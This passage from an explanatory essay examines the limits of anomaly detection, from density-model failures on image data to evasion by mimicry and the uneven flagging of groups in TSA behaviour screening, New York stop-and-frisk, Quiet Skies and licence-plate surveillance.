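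Le Lan and Dinh show that, under mild conditions, a reversible conversion of the data can give each observation any chosen density. They also built an image in which nearly all the pixels are shades of near-black, a few are white, and a few are a single dark gray. Most people would call the white pixels anomalous, but a perfect density model picks out only the dark gray ones. It rates the white pixels as normal as the near-black ones because the near-black pixels' probability is spread over a thousand times as many shades.

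Hardly anyone designs a log to mislead a detector, and the worst cases in the proof are unlikely to arise by accident. The choice of description still affects the ranking, and engineers often inherit that choice from a log format designed for troubleshooting. More data cannot remove this dependence, since the proof already assumes a perfect model. Le Lan and Dinh recommend scoring each observation by the ratio of two densities, one for normal data and one for a background of anomalies, because the ratio does not change with the description. This requires an explicit guess about what anomalies look like. They cite a parallel result that no test can do better than chance against a wholly unspecified alternative.

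### Foreign images that score as normal

In experiments, density models have failed even when the difference between the training data and the new data was obvious to anyone. For *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a neural density model, Glow, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of common things such as dogs, trucks and horses. They then tested it on photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data. They measured the results in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits the model would need to encode each color value in an image. A lower figure means the model assigns the image a higher likelihood.

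| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs used in training | 3.39 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs held back for testing | 3.46 |
| House numbers | 2.39 |

Glow rated the house numbers as more likely than the CIFAR-10 photographs it had learned from. The whole range of scores had shifted, so a few strange images did not cause this. The same thing happened when Glow was trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and when it was trained on celebrity faces and tested on house numbers. Two other kinds of neural density model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, failed in the same way. But a model trained on house numbers did not rate the CIFAR-10 photographs as more likely.

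For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues explained the effect by the averages and variances of the two sets of images. The house numbers have about the same average colors as the photographs but vary less, so they sit near the middle of the distribution, where the density is high but few of the photographs lie. In a bell curve with thousands of dimensions, the density is highest at the center, but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell far from it, because thousands of values are very unlikely to all be close to average at once.

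This suggests flagging inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposed such a test, which succeeded on many of the difficult pairs of image sets. But its performance on the same pair varied drastically between models. Le Lan and Dinh's conversions can also defeat this test.

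The failures seen with images may not occur at the same rate in security logs, but the mechanism behind them could still apply. A script that repeats one simple command all night might get a lower anomaly score from a density model than a day of office work, because the script's activity is less varied.

Li and colleagues examined a different kind of detector, built on a classifier, a network trained to sort inputs into known categories. Some of these detectors flag an input when the classifier has low confidence in its category. Others flag it when the features the classifier extracts are far from those of the training images. Both can fail because a network trained to tell cats from trucks learns only what separates cats from trucks. The researchers trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A standard distance measure gave a dog a higher anomaly score than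 an image from a category it was trained on only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Uncertainty was little better as a signal. Many ordinary photographs contain several objects, which makes their correct label legitimately uncertain, and detectors had trouble telling these photographs from foreign images. Across 14 classifiers, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of foreign ones. Larger models trained on more data did better, but even the features of the largest network tested could not separate all the foreign images from the familiar ones.

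The researchers improved the distance measure by more than ten percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful features. But they had to look at the foreign images to find those features, and the best features for one foreign collection made detection worse on others. A security team has the same difficulty with its logs. The logs may include the one measurement that would expose an intruder, but a score that gives similar weight to hundreds of other measurements can obscure it.

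Giving the software examples of images from outside its known categories helps only when later outside images resemble those examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards, porcupines and a third category, "other", using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third. It then recognized bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters or mice.

### What security researchers have objected to

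Computer security researchers had raised much the same complaint years before these experiments. Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, went through a selection of studies and found nine assumptions in them:

- About attacks: they are anomalous, they are rare, and anomalous activity is malicious.
- About training data: attack-free data are available, simulated data are representative, and network traffic does not change.
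- About use: false alarm rates above 1% are acceptable, everyone means the same thing by "malicious", and administrators can interpret anomalies.

Gates and Taylor thought Denning's premise might have been right for the single computers she considered in 1987. They argued that it fails on networks, where ordinary traffic varies so much that strange events are often harmless and attacks can look normal. They also noted that whether an event is malicious depends on local rules. File sharing between computers may be forbidden on a military network and routine in a university dormitory, so the same detector can have very different false positive rates in the two places even if its scores are the same.

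A detector's reported results can depend heavily on the choice of test data. A detector called LERAD, set to allow ten false alarms a day, caught 64% of attacks in a widely used set of simulated traffic and 40% in traffic from its developers' own university. The university figure comes from a small number of known attacks, so the gap is suggestive at best. Another system had a false alarm rate of 4% on one day of training data and 14% on the test data, but its developers did not make clear whether they were counting packets or whole sessions.

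Gates and Taylor called their paper a provocative discussion. They did not survey the whole field or test any detector, and they acknowledged that the old approach might be sound. Their paper is still useful because it separates Denning's hypothesis from its converse. In the notation above, the hypothesis is that hostile acts tend to have a low *p*(*x* | harmless). The converse is that acts with a low *p*(*x* | harmless) tend to be hostile. This is a claim about *p*(hostile | *x*), which also depends on *p*(*x* | hostile) and the base rate.

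In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few organizations used machine learning to detect intrusions despite so much research on it. They answered that finding attacks differs fundamentally from the tasks machine learning does well. An online store that recommends books has many examples of what its customers like, and a bad recommendation does almost no harm. An intrusion detector has to recognize things it has never seen, and its mistakes have serious consequences. Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between a detector's report that something is unusual and an administrator's need to know what it means for the network. They advised researchers who use machine learning to choose a narrow set of attacks for a detector to find and to work out why those attacks should show up in its data.

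Le Lan and Dinh's result shows that assuming attacks are spread evenly is not neutral, because an even spread over file sizes is very uneven over their logarithms. Anyone who chooses which quantities to record therefore makes a guess about attacks, even unintentionally. This challenges the defense of anomaly detection that new attacks have no signatures, and that an operator who knows nothing about them can justifiably assume only that they could be anywhere. Ruff and colleagues describe the even spread in roughly these terms, as a default that adds no information.

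That guess is often good, which probably best explains why anomaly detectors work when they do. When an engineer counts failed logins to catch password guessing, a high count is both rare and a strong sign of an attack, so the anomaly score comes close to the likelihood ratio. The detector can also catch a password-guessing program that nobody has seen before, because new attacks often share a step with old ones and the engineer knew which step to watch.

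Feyereisl and Aickelin make a similar point by comparing detectors with forensic analysts, who search a log with some idea of what they hope to find. A system that learns from known attacks may also detect others. The malware classifier from Berlin and colleagues detected samples that antivirus products had missed, though these were not necessarily new kinds of attack.

### When the baseline moves or already contains attacks

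Normal behavior changes, and a model of last year's behavior will flag the change as an anomaly. If a company lets its staff work from home, thousands of harmless logins will come from unfamiliar addresses. Ruff and colleagues distinguish three kinds of deviation, using a model of cats as an example. A dog is a true anomaly, a cat of a rare breed is an outlier, and a cat of a newly developed breed is a novelty that the model should be updated to include. The methods for finding all three are essentially the same, so an operator cannot tell from a high score alone whether to investigate the observation or retrain the detector on it.

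Frequent retraining reduces these false alarms, but it gives a patient attacker a way to move the baseline, as Axelsson warned. Suppose a detector flags any account that copies more than 1.5 times as much data as it did the day before. An intruder who increases his copying by 40% a day never sets it off, and after two weeks he is copying 111 times as much as when he started. Comparing each day with the same month a year earlier would expose him, but would also flag everyone whose job has changed since then.

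Attacks may also be in the training data from the start. If a share η of the training data is hostile, the model learns a mixture:

*p*(*x* in training) = *p*(*x* | harmless) × (1 − η + η × Λ(*x*))

The factor in brackets is how many times as common *x* seems among harmless users as it really is. For an act with a likelihood ratio of 1, the factor equals 1, so contamination makes no difference. If an act is 1,000 times as common among attackers as among harmless users, data that is 1% hostile makes it seem 11 times as common as it is. Contamination therefore does the most to hide the acts that best identify an attacker.

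Clean data are hard to get, because someone would have to find every attack in them first. According to Gates and Taylor, some researchers used simulated traffic and others looked for regularities. One group kept only connections that fitted patterns common to three different days, assuming that attacks would not persist that long. An intruder who stays for months would pass this filter. Some methods tolerate a degree of contamination. An operator can also draw the boundary of normal behavior more tightly to keep unnoticed attacks outside it, but Ruff and colleagues note that this usually causes more false alarms.

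### Attackers who act normally

The likelihood ratio also limits what any detector can do against an attacker who imitates ordinary users. The attacker controls *p*(*x* | hostile). If he can match it to *p*(*x* | harmless) for everything the system records, the ratio is 1 everywhere, and even a detector built with complete knowledge of both distributions would do no better than chance. In the example with three acts, the best possible gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate is 24.9 percentage points, all of it from mass copying. An attacker who copies files only as often as employees do reduces the gap to zero.

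To evade a detector, an attacker needs some idea of what it classifies as normal. Gates and Taylor describe work by Tan and colleagues, who looked for blind spots in detectors on individual computers and then altered attacks to fit those blind spots. Defenders can respond by having the detector analyze longer sequences of acts, since a sequence may be very unusual even when each act in it is routine. The attacker can then try to imitate normal sequences too, although this gets harder the more he has to match.

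Having to imitate normal behavior can also slow an attacker down. If he copies data no faster than an ordinary employee, stealing a large database may take him months, during which someone may find him by other means. Monitoring can therefore help even if it never flags him, but it helps little when the attack is a single ordinary-looking act, such as approving one fraudulent payment.

In *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, Inoue and Somayaji (2007) thought researchers had become too preoccupied with attacks that mimic normal programs. They accepted that these attacks can be a serious threat in some circumstances, but considered them no more important than false positives or the range of attacks a detector covers. They argued that every detector involves compromises, and that one designed mainly to defeat mimicry will almost certainly do worse in other respects.

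## Why some groups are flagged more often

An attacker who imitates ordinary users gets a low anomaly score, while a harmless person whose everyday behavior is unusual gets a high one. That person may be unable to change their behavior or may not know that it matters. If such people mostly belong to one group, the detector flags that group more often, even though its rule doesn't use group membership and the group's members are no more hostile than anyone else.

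### A neutral rule with unequal results

Suppose a detector scores everyone who passes through a train station and flags anyone who scores above 2. 95% of the people belong to a majority group whose scores follow a bell curve centered on 0. The other 5% belong to a minority group whose scores follow a bell curve centered on 1.5. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and hostile people are equally rare in both groups.

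The alert threshold is 2 standard deviations above the majority's average but only 0.5 above the minority's, so the detector flags 2.3% of the majority and 31% of the minority. Out of 100,000 people, it flags 2,161 from the majority and 1,543 from the minority, which means the minority makes up 5% of the people but 42% of those flagged.

An operator with too many alerts would normally raise the cutoff:

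| Cutoff | Majority flagged | Minority flagged | Minority's share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 69% | 19% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 31% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 6.7% | 72% |

When the cutoff rises from 2 to 3, only 334 members of the minority still set off an alert, but the majority's alerts fall by a larger proportion. A member of the minority is about 14 times as likely as a member of the majority to set off an alert at a cutoff of 2, and about 50 times as likely at a cutoff of 3. A modest difference between the groups' averages produces a very large ratio between their alert rates far out in the tail, where anomaly detectors operate.

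*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) finds the same pattern in systems that count matches. In its example, a system checks 100 attributes of each resident, such as places visited, against lists of suspicious activity and flags anyone with at least three matches. Innocent residents match each attribute 0.5% of the time in one neighborhood and 2% of the time in a second, more heavily surveilled neighborhood. The system flags 1.4% of innocent people in the first neighborhood and 32.3% in the second, so a fourfold difference in the rate of chance matches makes the rate of false alerts more than 22 times as high. This can happen even if residents of both neighborhoods behave the same way, because the more the system records about a person, the more chances it has to find a match.

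Setting a separate threshold for each neighborhood could nearly remove this disparity. If the system required six matches in the second neighborhood, it would flag about 1.7% of the innocent people there. Pollanen concludes that adjusting the threshold cannot remove the disparity, but he is right only about a single threshold for everyone.

### Harmless differences in behavior

A group often scores higher because its members do act differently, for reasons unrelated to hostility. The leaked TSA checklist included a trembling voice, a flushed face, fast blinking, vague answers and well-rehearsed answers that may not answer the question, according to a 2017 analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group that obtained the agency's files through a lawsuit. Some people's voices tremble every day because of a medical condition. A traveler who speaks little English may prepare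 a few sentences in advance and then use the wrong one. Many autistic people find eye contact uncomfortable, so an officer who expects it may think they are being evasive.

The TSA had reason to worry about such mistakes, because its own files included a medical article explaining that even clinicians can find it very hard to work out why a patient trembles. Airport officers had no clinical training and saw each passenger only briefly.

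Personality and culture can have a similar effect. A 2010 review by the psychologist Aldert Vrij and colleagues, which GAO cites, found that observers may mistake introverts' awkwardness or socially anxious people's tension for deception, and that people easily misread behavior that is natural in another ethnic group. Vrij had earlier described studies in which white observers interpreted nonverbal habits typical of an ethnic group as signs of lying.

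SPOT's rule about allowing for conditions at the checkpoint does not protect a passenger who trembles wherever she is, because an officer who has never met her cannot know that trembling is normal for her.

Behavior screening plausibly flags autistic travelers, people with tremors and people who speak little English more often than others, but there seem to be no published measurements of this effect. Evidence from airport body scanners suggests that it could matter. The scanners are designed to detect hidden objects rather than hostile intent, but they can also mistake an unusual body or unusual clothing for a threat. Civil rights organizations reported that the TSA's scanners regularly set off alarms for passengers with coarse hair, religious headwear or prostheses. Officials at all four airports that GAO visited for a 2022 report agreed that the scanners or other practices could lead to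 extra screening more often for some passengers, including transgender and disabled people.

### Small groups in the data

A learned detector can also treat a small group badly because it has seen few examples of that group. Suppose a company tries to be fair by giving each team its own baseline, and one team has only 20 people. That team's calculated average will typically be wrong by about 0.22 standard deviations, and sometimes by twice that. If the average is 0.44 too low, a cutoff meant to flag 2.3% of the team will flag 5.9%. If it is 0.44 too high, the cutoff will flag only 0.7%. More data solves this problem, since with 2,000 people the typical error shrinks to about 0.02.

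More data does not help when a group is flagged because it makes up a small share of the population. Suppose 5% of a hospital's staff work at night, and their logins are as regular as the day staff's but happen at different hours. A density model, which scores an event by how rare it is, will rate a typical night login as 19 times as rare as a typical day login, because there are 19 times as many day staff. The night login's anomaly score is therefore higher by log 19, or about 2.9. The model's estimate of rarity is correct, so collecting ten times as many logins from the same hospital would leave the ratio at 19. An autoencoder may do worse still, because it is trained to reduce the average error, and 95% of its training examples come from the day staff.

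The hospital can fix this by modeling each shift separately, but it must first realize that the shift matters and record who works which one. That is easy for shifts but much harder for religion, disability or native language, which many organizations have good reasons not to record.

Small numbers also make unequal treatment hard to establish. An auditor who divides people by age, sex and nationality may test 200 subgroups. Even if the detector treats them all equally, tests at the usual 5% level will find about ten false disparities. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) addresses this by limiting the expected share of reported disparities that are false. One standard way to do this, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks the subgroups by how unlikely their results would be under equal treatment. With 200 subgroups and a 5% limit, the probability threshold is 0.00025 for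 the least likely result, 0.0005 for the next, and so on. The auditor reports every subgroup down to the last one whose result falls below its threshold. The guarantee holds only as samples become large, so it is least reliable for the small groups that most need an audit.

### Indicators as cover for appearance

A human observer can also choose a passenger by appearance and then find a sign to justify the choice, which is easy when the list has 94 signs and includes yawning. TSA procedures barred officers from considering race, religion, national origin or disability, but several investigations examined claims that officers did so anyway.

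The clearest finding came from Newark, where two behavior detection managers from Boston finished an internal inquiry in January 2010. According to GAO, they concluded that profiling had been directed and carried out "on a limited basis". They found no evidence of a quota for referrals, although many officers believed that more referrals led to promotion. Files the ACLU obtained describe a manager who told officers to refer Dominicans, Mexicans and Puerto Ricans, and to record behaviors that passengers had not shown. TSA officials told GAO that the manager was fired, but the ACLU cites an order in which a judge rejected the manager's challenge to a demotion.

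The findings were different in Honolulu. In 2011, two officers anonymously accused two colleagues of targeting Latino passengers and inventing behaviors to get them arrested. TSA investigators did not find enough evidence to support the accusation. They could check the ethnicity of some passengers whom officers had referred to the police, but not of the much larger number sent for a search, because the TSA did not record it. A 2013 inquiry in Chicago found no evidence of profiling, but it relied mainly on data about nine passengers.

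More than 30 officers in Boston said the program had become a magnet for racial profiling, according to Security Magazine's *Racial Profiling Rife at Boston Airport, Officers Say* (2012), which summarized a New York Times report. They described colleagues who singled out Hispanic people traveling to Miami and Black people wearing baseball caps backward. In July 2013, the DHS Inspector General reported finding no indication that officers had racially profiled passengers to meet quotas, but did find evidence of "appearance profiling". DHS told GAO that the Inspector General could not substantiate the allegations, but GAO pointed out that this summary omitted the evidence of appearance profiling.

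The DHS Office of Inspector General (2019) interviewed roughly 30 current and former staff about later allegations against a TSA supervisor. None confirmed the specific claims, though some described other alleged profiling in the program.

It is hard to tell from these inquiries how common profiling was. GAO asked 25 randomly selected officers at four airports whether they had seen it, and five said they had, including at least one at each airport. Another seven officers contacted GAO on their own to report it. GAO did not verify these accounts, and the sample was too small to represent the whole workforce. Still, the accounts make it unlikely that Newark was the only airport with a problem.

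The TSA counted any arrest as a success, including arrests over immigration status, which may have encouraged profiling. The Newark investigators thought it reasonable to conclude that several officers had followed a procedure for identifying illegal immigrants. This could have increased arrests and made SPOT look more effective without making officers any better at finding attackers. In August 2012, the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered the TSA to tell supervisors that performance reviews should not depend on high numbers of referrals or on arrest rates.

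The list of suspicious signs can also include appearance. One of SPOT's signs was a face pale from the recent shaving of a beard. Citing police training material from 2005, the ACLU argues that this sign almost certainly began as a description of Muslim men, and that later lists omitted the religion but kept the shave. The ACLU opposed the program and inferred the sign's history from similar documents, but the inference is reasonable. Even if an officer applied the sign to every passenger in the same way, it would still apply mainly to men who had recently worn beards.

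### What the TSA's records could not show

GAO tried to find out whether officers referred some groups more often than others. SPOT's database had no field for race or gender. A separate law enforcement database let officers enter race, but they did so inconsistently, and no common identifier linked its records to SPOT's, so the auditors dropped the analysis. In March 2013, the TSA told them it planned to test collecting data on race and national origin at about five airports. The plan included measuring who flies, which is necessary for calculating each group's referral rate. In November 2022, GAO reported that the TSA had not collected the referral data needed to tell whether its screening practices affected some passengers more than others, and DHS agreed to collect it.

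Complaints are a poor substitute for data on who gets flagged. The TSA received about 3,700 complaints of civil rights violations in passenger screening between October 2015 and February 2018, according to a 2019 GAO report. About half lacked details such as the airport or the date. The office responsible reviewed 2,059 complaints, including some that arrived by other routes, and found indications of potential discrimination and unprofessional conduct in 1,066. But these complaints concerned checkpoint screening in general, not just behavior detection, and an indication is weaker than a finding that discrimination occurred. The total also depends on who complains, and all seven organizations that GAO interviewed for its 2022 report said passengers often don't know how to file a complaint.

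Until October 2019, the checklists that supervisors used to oversee behavior detection did not include a check for profiling. The TSA added one after GAO recommended it. By then, according to the Inspector General, the agency had largely stopped using behavior detection to refer travelers for extra screening.

Even complete records of race would not show why officers referred one group more often. The cause could be harmless differences in behavior, a badly chosen baseline or prejudice. The small 2010 airport study conducted abroad came closer to separating these explanations. The apparent advantage of choosing passengers by behavior disappeared when the comparison group looked similar. However, the study measured success by a decision of security staff, which a passenger's appearance may also have influenced, so it is evidence of whom staff found suspicious rather than who was dangerous.

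### Stops for "furtive movements"

New York City has much better records, because its officers had to fill in a form after each stop and noted the person's race. In *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al*, federal judge Shira Scheindlin (2013) examined 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012. Officers could justify a stop by checking boxes on the form, and they checked "furtive movements" on roughly 42% of forms.

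Two officers explained in court what they took the term to mean. One listed changing direction, fidgeting, looking over a shoulder, adjusting a belt, shaking and stuttering. The other described someone sitting on a bench outside a building who bends down and quickly stands up again. Almost everyone does some of these things on an ordinary walk, and some people cannot help stuttering.

The police took no further action after 88% of the stops. Officers frisked people for weapons in about half of all stops, and 98.5% of those frisks found none.

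| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of stops | 52% | 31% | 10% |
| Share of residents, 2010 | 23% | 29% | 33% |
| Stops that found a weapon | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Stops that found other contraband | 1.8% | 1.7% | 2.3% |

Police stopped Black residents roughly seven times as often per capita as White residents. The city argued that stops should be compared with the race of crime suspects, not residents. Scheindlin rejected this because nearly everyone the police stopped was innocent, and there is no reason to assume that innocent people resemble the local suspects. She preferred a benchmark that combined local population with local crime rates, to account for where the police were working. By that measure, Black and Hispanic people were still more likely to be stopped than White people in the same area, including in areas with little crime.

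Officers found weapons and contraband less often when they stopped Black and Hispanic people, which suggests that they stopped them on weaker evidence. After allowing for other factors, the odds that a stop led to any enforcement were 8% lower if the person was Black. But these rates can differ even when officers apply the same standard to everyone. Suppose officers stop anyone with at least a 1% chance of carrying a weapon. If a few White people carry weapons openly, so that stopping them almost always turns up a weapon, the average rate for White people will be higher. Equal rates can also mislead. In the station example, if the score has nothing to do with hostility, a flag is equally likely to be right in both groups, even though harmless members of one group are 14 times as likely to be flagged.

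In a 2016 study of New York stops for suspected weapon possession, Sharad Goel, Justin Rao and Ravi Shroff used information available before each stop to estimate its chance of finding a weapon. In more than 40% of the stops, the chance was below 1%, and a disproportionate share of these stops involved Black and Hispanic people. The researchers found two reasons for this disparity. Officers stopped people of every race on weaker evidence in high-crime, mostly minority areas, especially in public housing. Officers also stopped minorities on weaker evidence than White people in similar situations. Making only the 6% of stops most likely to find a weapon would have recovered most of the weapons and reduced the racial disparity.

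Scheindlin ruled that the city had violated the plaintiffs' constitutional rights by stopping people without reasonable suspicion and by targeting racial groups. She stressed that she was judging whether the practice was constitutional, not whether it reduced crime. Stops rarely found a weapon, according to her figures, but the figures don't measure whether the fear of being stopped deterred people from carrying one.

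### Equalizing the flags

The simplest way to equalize flag rates is to measure each person against their own group. In the station example, the cutoff would stay at 2 for the majority and rise to 3.5 for the minority, and the detector would flag 2.3% of each group.

Whether this makes the detector worse depends on what the score measures. Suppose first that the score is useful, and that being hostile adds 2 points to anyone's score:

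| Cutoff | Harmless majority flagged | Harmless minority flagged | Hostile majority flagged | Hostile minority flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for everyone | 2.3% | 31% | 50% | 93% |
| 2 above own group's average | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.79 above own group's average | 3.7% | 3.7% | 58% | 58% |

The second row has fewer false alarms than the first but misses more hostile members of the minority. The third row has the same number of false alarms as the first but catches 58% of all hostile people instead of 52%, because fewer alerts go to harmless members of the minority than with the single cutoff. Correcting for a harmless difference therefore makes this detector both fairer and more accurate.

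The result depends on hostility being equally common in the two groups. If it is more common in one, a detector catches more hostile people overall by using a somewhat lower cutoff for that group, and forcing equal flag rates gives up some of that gain. A bank may reasonably keep a closer watch on employees who can approve payments. But there are usually far too few terrorist attackers to estimate such a difference between ethnic or religious groups, and arrest counts partly reflect whom officers chose to search.

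Separate cutoffs also require the operator to know and use each person's group. Using race this way creates a legal problem in the United States. As Scheindlin explains, a government policy that expressly classifies people by race is unconstitutional unless it survives strict scrutiny, the courts' most demanding test.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make detectors fairer. In 2020, Ian Davidson and S. S. Ravi proposed a framework for checking whether a detector's list of outliers is fair. FairOD, which Shubhranshu Shekhar and colleagues published in 2021, changes how the detector is trained. It starts with an autoencoder and adds a penalty when scores depend on group membership. A second term in the training objective preserves the order of scores within each group, so that the detector can't avoid the penalty by flagging people at random. FairOD requires people's group membership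 during training but not when it scores them. In tests on artificial and real data, it flagged groups at similar rates and detected anomalies about as well as ordinary methods.

Also in 2021, Hongjing Zhang and Davidson modified a one-class method, which draws a boundary around normal data. They trained a second network to guess each person's group from the transformed data, while the detector learned to make those guesses fail. This removed much of the unfairness they measured, with little loss of accuracy. But if a measurement reveals both a person's group and something about real threats, hiding the group may also hide the threat.

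These methods aim for different kinds of equality. *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (2025) adapts a detector made of many small models to COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants, and treats the risk of reoffending as the anomaly. It tests a fairness penalty, removing up to 10% of the small models, and weighting the models unequally as ways to make the detector rank people equally well in two age groups, divided at 25. The paper presents this as a toy example, and reoffending is far more common than the threats most security systems look for.

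A detector can also rank people equally accurately within each group but flag the groups at very different rates. If hostility adds 2 points in the station example, a randomly chosen hostile person outscores a randomly chosen harmless person 92% of the time within either group. The detector is fair by this standard, but a cutoff of 2 still flags 31% of harmless people in the minority group and 2.3% of those in the majority.

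Now suppose the score is unrelated to hostility. Separate cutoffs still bring the flag rate to 2.3% in both groups, so the minority no longer receives a disproportionate share of false alarms. This helps the people who would otherwise have been searched. But the detector also flags only 2.3% of the hostile people in each group, the same share it would catch by flagging people at random. Equalizing the flag rates doesn't make a flagged person any more likely to be hostile than an unflagged one.

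## Flagging people by their travel and movements

In the United States, the search for suspicious travelers has partly shifted from officers watching faces to software analyzing records of people's movements. An auditor can use these records to check years later which trips a rule flagged, which isn't possible with an officer's impression. But the records show only where someone went, so the agency still has to guess why.

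### Quiet Skies

The TSA set up the Quiet Skies program in 2012 to give extra screening to passengers who were unknown to it but might pose a higher risk, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Sends Letter to TSA Administrator on Quiet Skies Program*. It applied rules to travel records, such as which countries a passenger had recently visited, and put anyone who matched on a list. In 2018 it extended the program beyond the checkpoint by having air marshals watch listed passengers in airports and during flights, HSToday reports. The Boston Globe revealed the program that July and reported that passengers stayed on the list for up to 90 days or three encounters, whichever came first.

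According to The Points Guy's *TSA Quiet Skies Under Fire*, the air marshals' checklist of behavior to look for included going to the bathroom, touching one's face, staring and a jumping Adam's apple. It also included watching people who seemed to be observing the air marshals or the passenger, so a traveler might look suspicious for noticing something odd around him.

The travel rule and the checklist could both flag someone for the same harmless trip. A passenger on his way home from Istanbul might fit the rule because of where he has been, and match the checklist because he is exhausted from the trip and stares and rubs his face.

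A TSA spokesman defended the program in 2018 by comparing the air marshals to a police officer posted on a corner where trouble is more likely. The comparison is fair if the rules picked out riskier passengers, but the TSA had no good way of knowing whether they did. An audit by the department's Inspector General (DHS OIG, 2020) found that the agency had not developed performance goals or measures to show that Quiet Skies worked. The agency had not always followed its own guidance, and no central office made sure that its branches handled passenger data properly. Software faults in 2017 and 2018 kept some people on the list, according to AviationPros' *TSA Program Kept Surveilling Some Travelers Without Reason, Audit Finds*. The TSA accepted both of the audit's recommendations and continued the program.

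According to The Points Guy, the audit reported that from fiscal year 2015 to 2019, the program led to a passenger being refused travel only once.

Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended Quiet Skies on June 5, 2025. Her department said the program had cost $200 million a year without stopping a single terrorist attack, and that officials had used it to target political opponents and benefit allies (The Hill, *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program*). The House Oversight Committee (2025) repeated the charge of politicization and asked for more documents. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, denied the charge and accused Noem of lying about the program and politicizing the department herself (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics*, 2025).

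So few passengers plan attacks that even an excellent program could run for 13 years without encountering one, so the complaint that Quiet Skies never stopped an attack is weaker than it sounds. The lack of performance measures is a better reason to have ended the program. For example, the TSA could have given listed passengers and a random sample of passengers the same search, then compared the share in each group who carried prohibited items. Carrying a prohibited item is only a surrogate for planning an attack, but the comparison would have shown whether the travel rules identified even those passengers better than chance.

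### What plate readers record

The Border Patrol searches license plate records for unusual travel. Tau and Burke found that the agency disguises many of its cameras as traffic equipment, such as the orange barrels along highways. Some cameras photograph the driver's face as well as the plate. The agency can add scans from the Drug Enforcement Administration and from private companies. For a time it had access to at least 1,600 plate readers in 22 states through one company, Flock Safety. One Border Patrol official boasted of seeing that a vehicle had been to Dallas, Little Rock and Atlanta before it arrived south of San Antonio.

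The software can compare each scanned plate with a "hot list" of vehicles that police already want, which is signature detection. It can also examine where a vehicle came from, where it went and by which route, and flag a pattern that looks abnormal. Hot-list matching can go badly wrong. In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, police held a mother and her family at gunpoint because their plate matched that of a stolen motorcycle from Montana, CBS News reports. But an officer can discover that mistake in seconds by comparing the vehicle and the state on the plate with the record. When the software flags an unusual trip, the officer has no such record to check, and the driver has to explain where she has been.

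Tau and Burke list several things that the Border Patrol has treated as suspicious, including driving on back roads, using a rental car and making a short trip to the border region. These signs have some logic, because a smuggler who wants to avoid a checkpoint needs another road and may prefer to risk a rental car rather than his own. But the same behavior is ordinary for people who live on back roads, rent cars for work or have relatives near the border.

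Such people may set off the same rule repeatedly. By 2023, Alek Schott expected to visit customers in south Texas about once a week, driving through Bexar County twice each week, according to the Institute for Justice's *Original Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Retrospective Relief* (2023). During the 2022 stop, Deputy Joel Babb asked Schott whether anyone had also stopped him on the way down, and remarked that he "probably got the same type of stop".

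Gaps in the records can also count against a driver. *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, 2026), a piece for the ACLU, gives Grace Knowles's account of being stopped in September 2025. Knowles, who is from Virginia, was between jobs and driving around the country. The officer first told her that she had stayed too long in the left lane, and later that he worked for the FBI and that a scan of her plate had shown suspicious travel patterns. She had said that she was coming from New Orleans, but he thought she was lying because he had no scans of her plate there. A pamphlet from a whiskey museum persuaded him that she was telling the truth. He then showed her a map of the places where cameras had photographed her car.

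The account comes from Knowles alone, and Stanley does not identify the system the officer used. If Knowles remembers it correctly, the officer treated a lack of scans as evidence about the driver, though it may only have reflected where the cameras were.

### The agency's and the company's defenses

The Border Patrol's parent agency, Customs and Border Protection, told Tau and Burke that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under a strict policy framework and within the law. It declined to discuss how it uses them in practice, citing national security. Its response gives no information about how often the flags are right.

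Flock has denied this. "We do not engage in predictive policing," a spokesperson told Reason (*Was It a Coincidental Traffic Stop or AI-Powered Surveillance?*, 2026). The spokesperson said the readers send alerts about vehicles with known links to crimes and missing people, and that the company logs every search. But Greenwood (2026) reports in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* that Flock has advertised a feature called Multi-State Insights, which alerts police when "suspect vehicles" turn up in several states. Other features identify vehicles that cameras repeatedly record together.

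The two positions are compatible if police already suspect a vehicle before the software traces it through several states. But Stanley reads the company's marketing as an offer to create suspicion where there was none, and says Flock boasted of using AI to find suspicious travel patterns. Police could settle the disagreement by publishing what triggers an alert.

### How a flag becomes a traffic stop

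An odd route is not a traffic offense, so officers usually find another reason to stop the car. Police and Border Patrol agents call this a "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stop, the last because it keeps the federal tip separate from the official explanation. Babb said under oath that "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for" under the Texas traffic code. Police said they stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, the delivery driver carrying cash, for driving 50 miles per hour in a 45 zone.

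Officers can make a tip sound more certain as they pass it on. Babb told the dog handler who came to search Schott's truck that it was "the one I've been looking for" and one of a pair driving in tandem. According to Schott's complaint, both statements were false. Even after a trial, published accounts differ on the tip's source. Tau and Burke name the Border Patrol, while Stanley names a federal fusion center, an office that shares intelligence among agencies.

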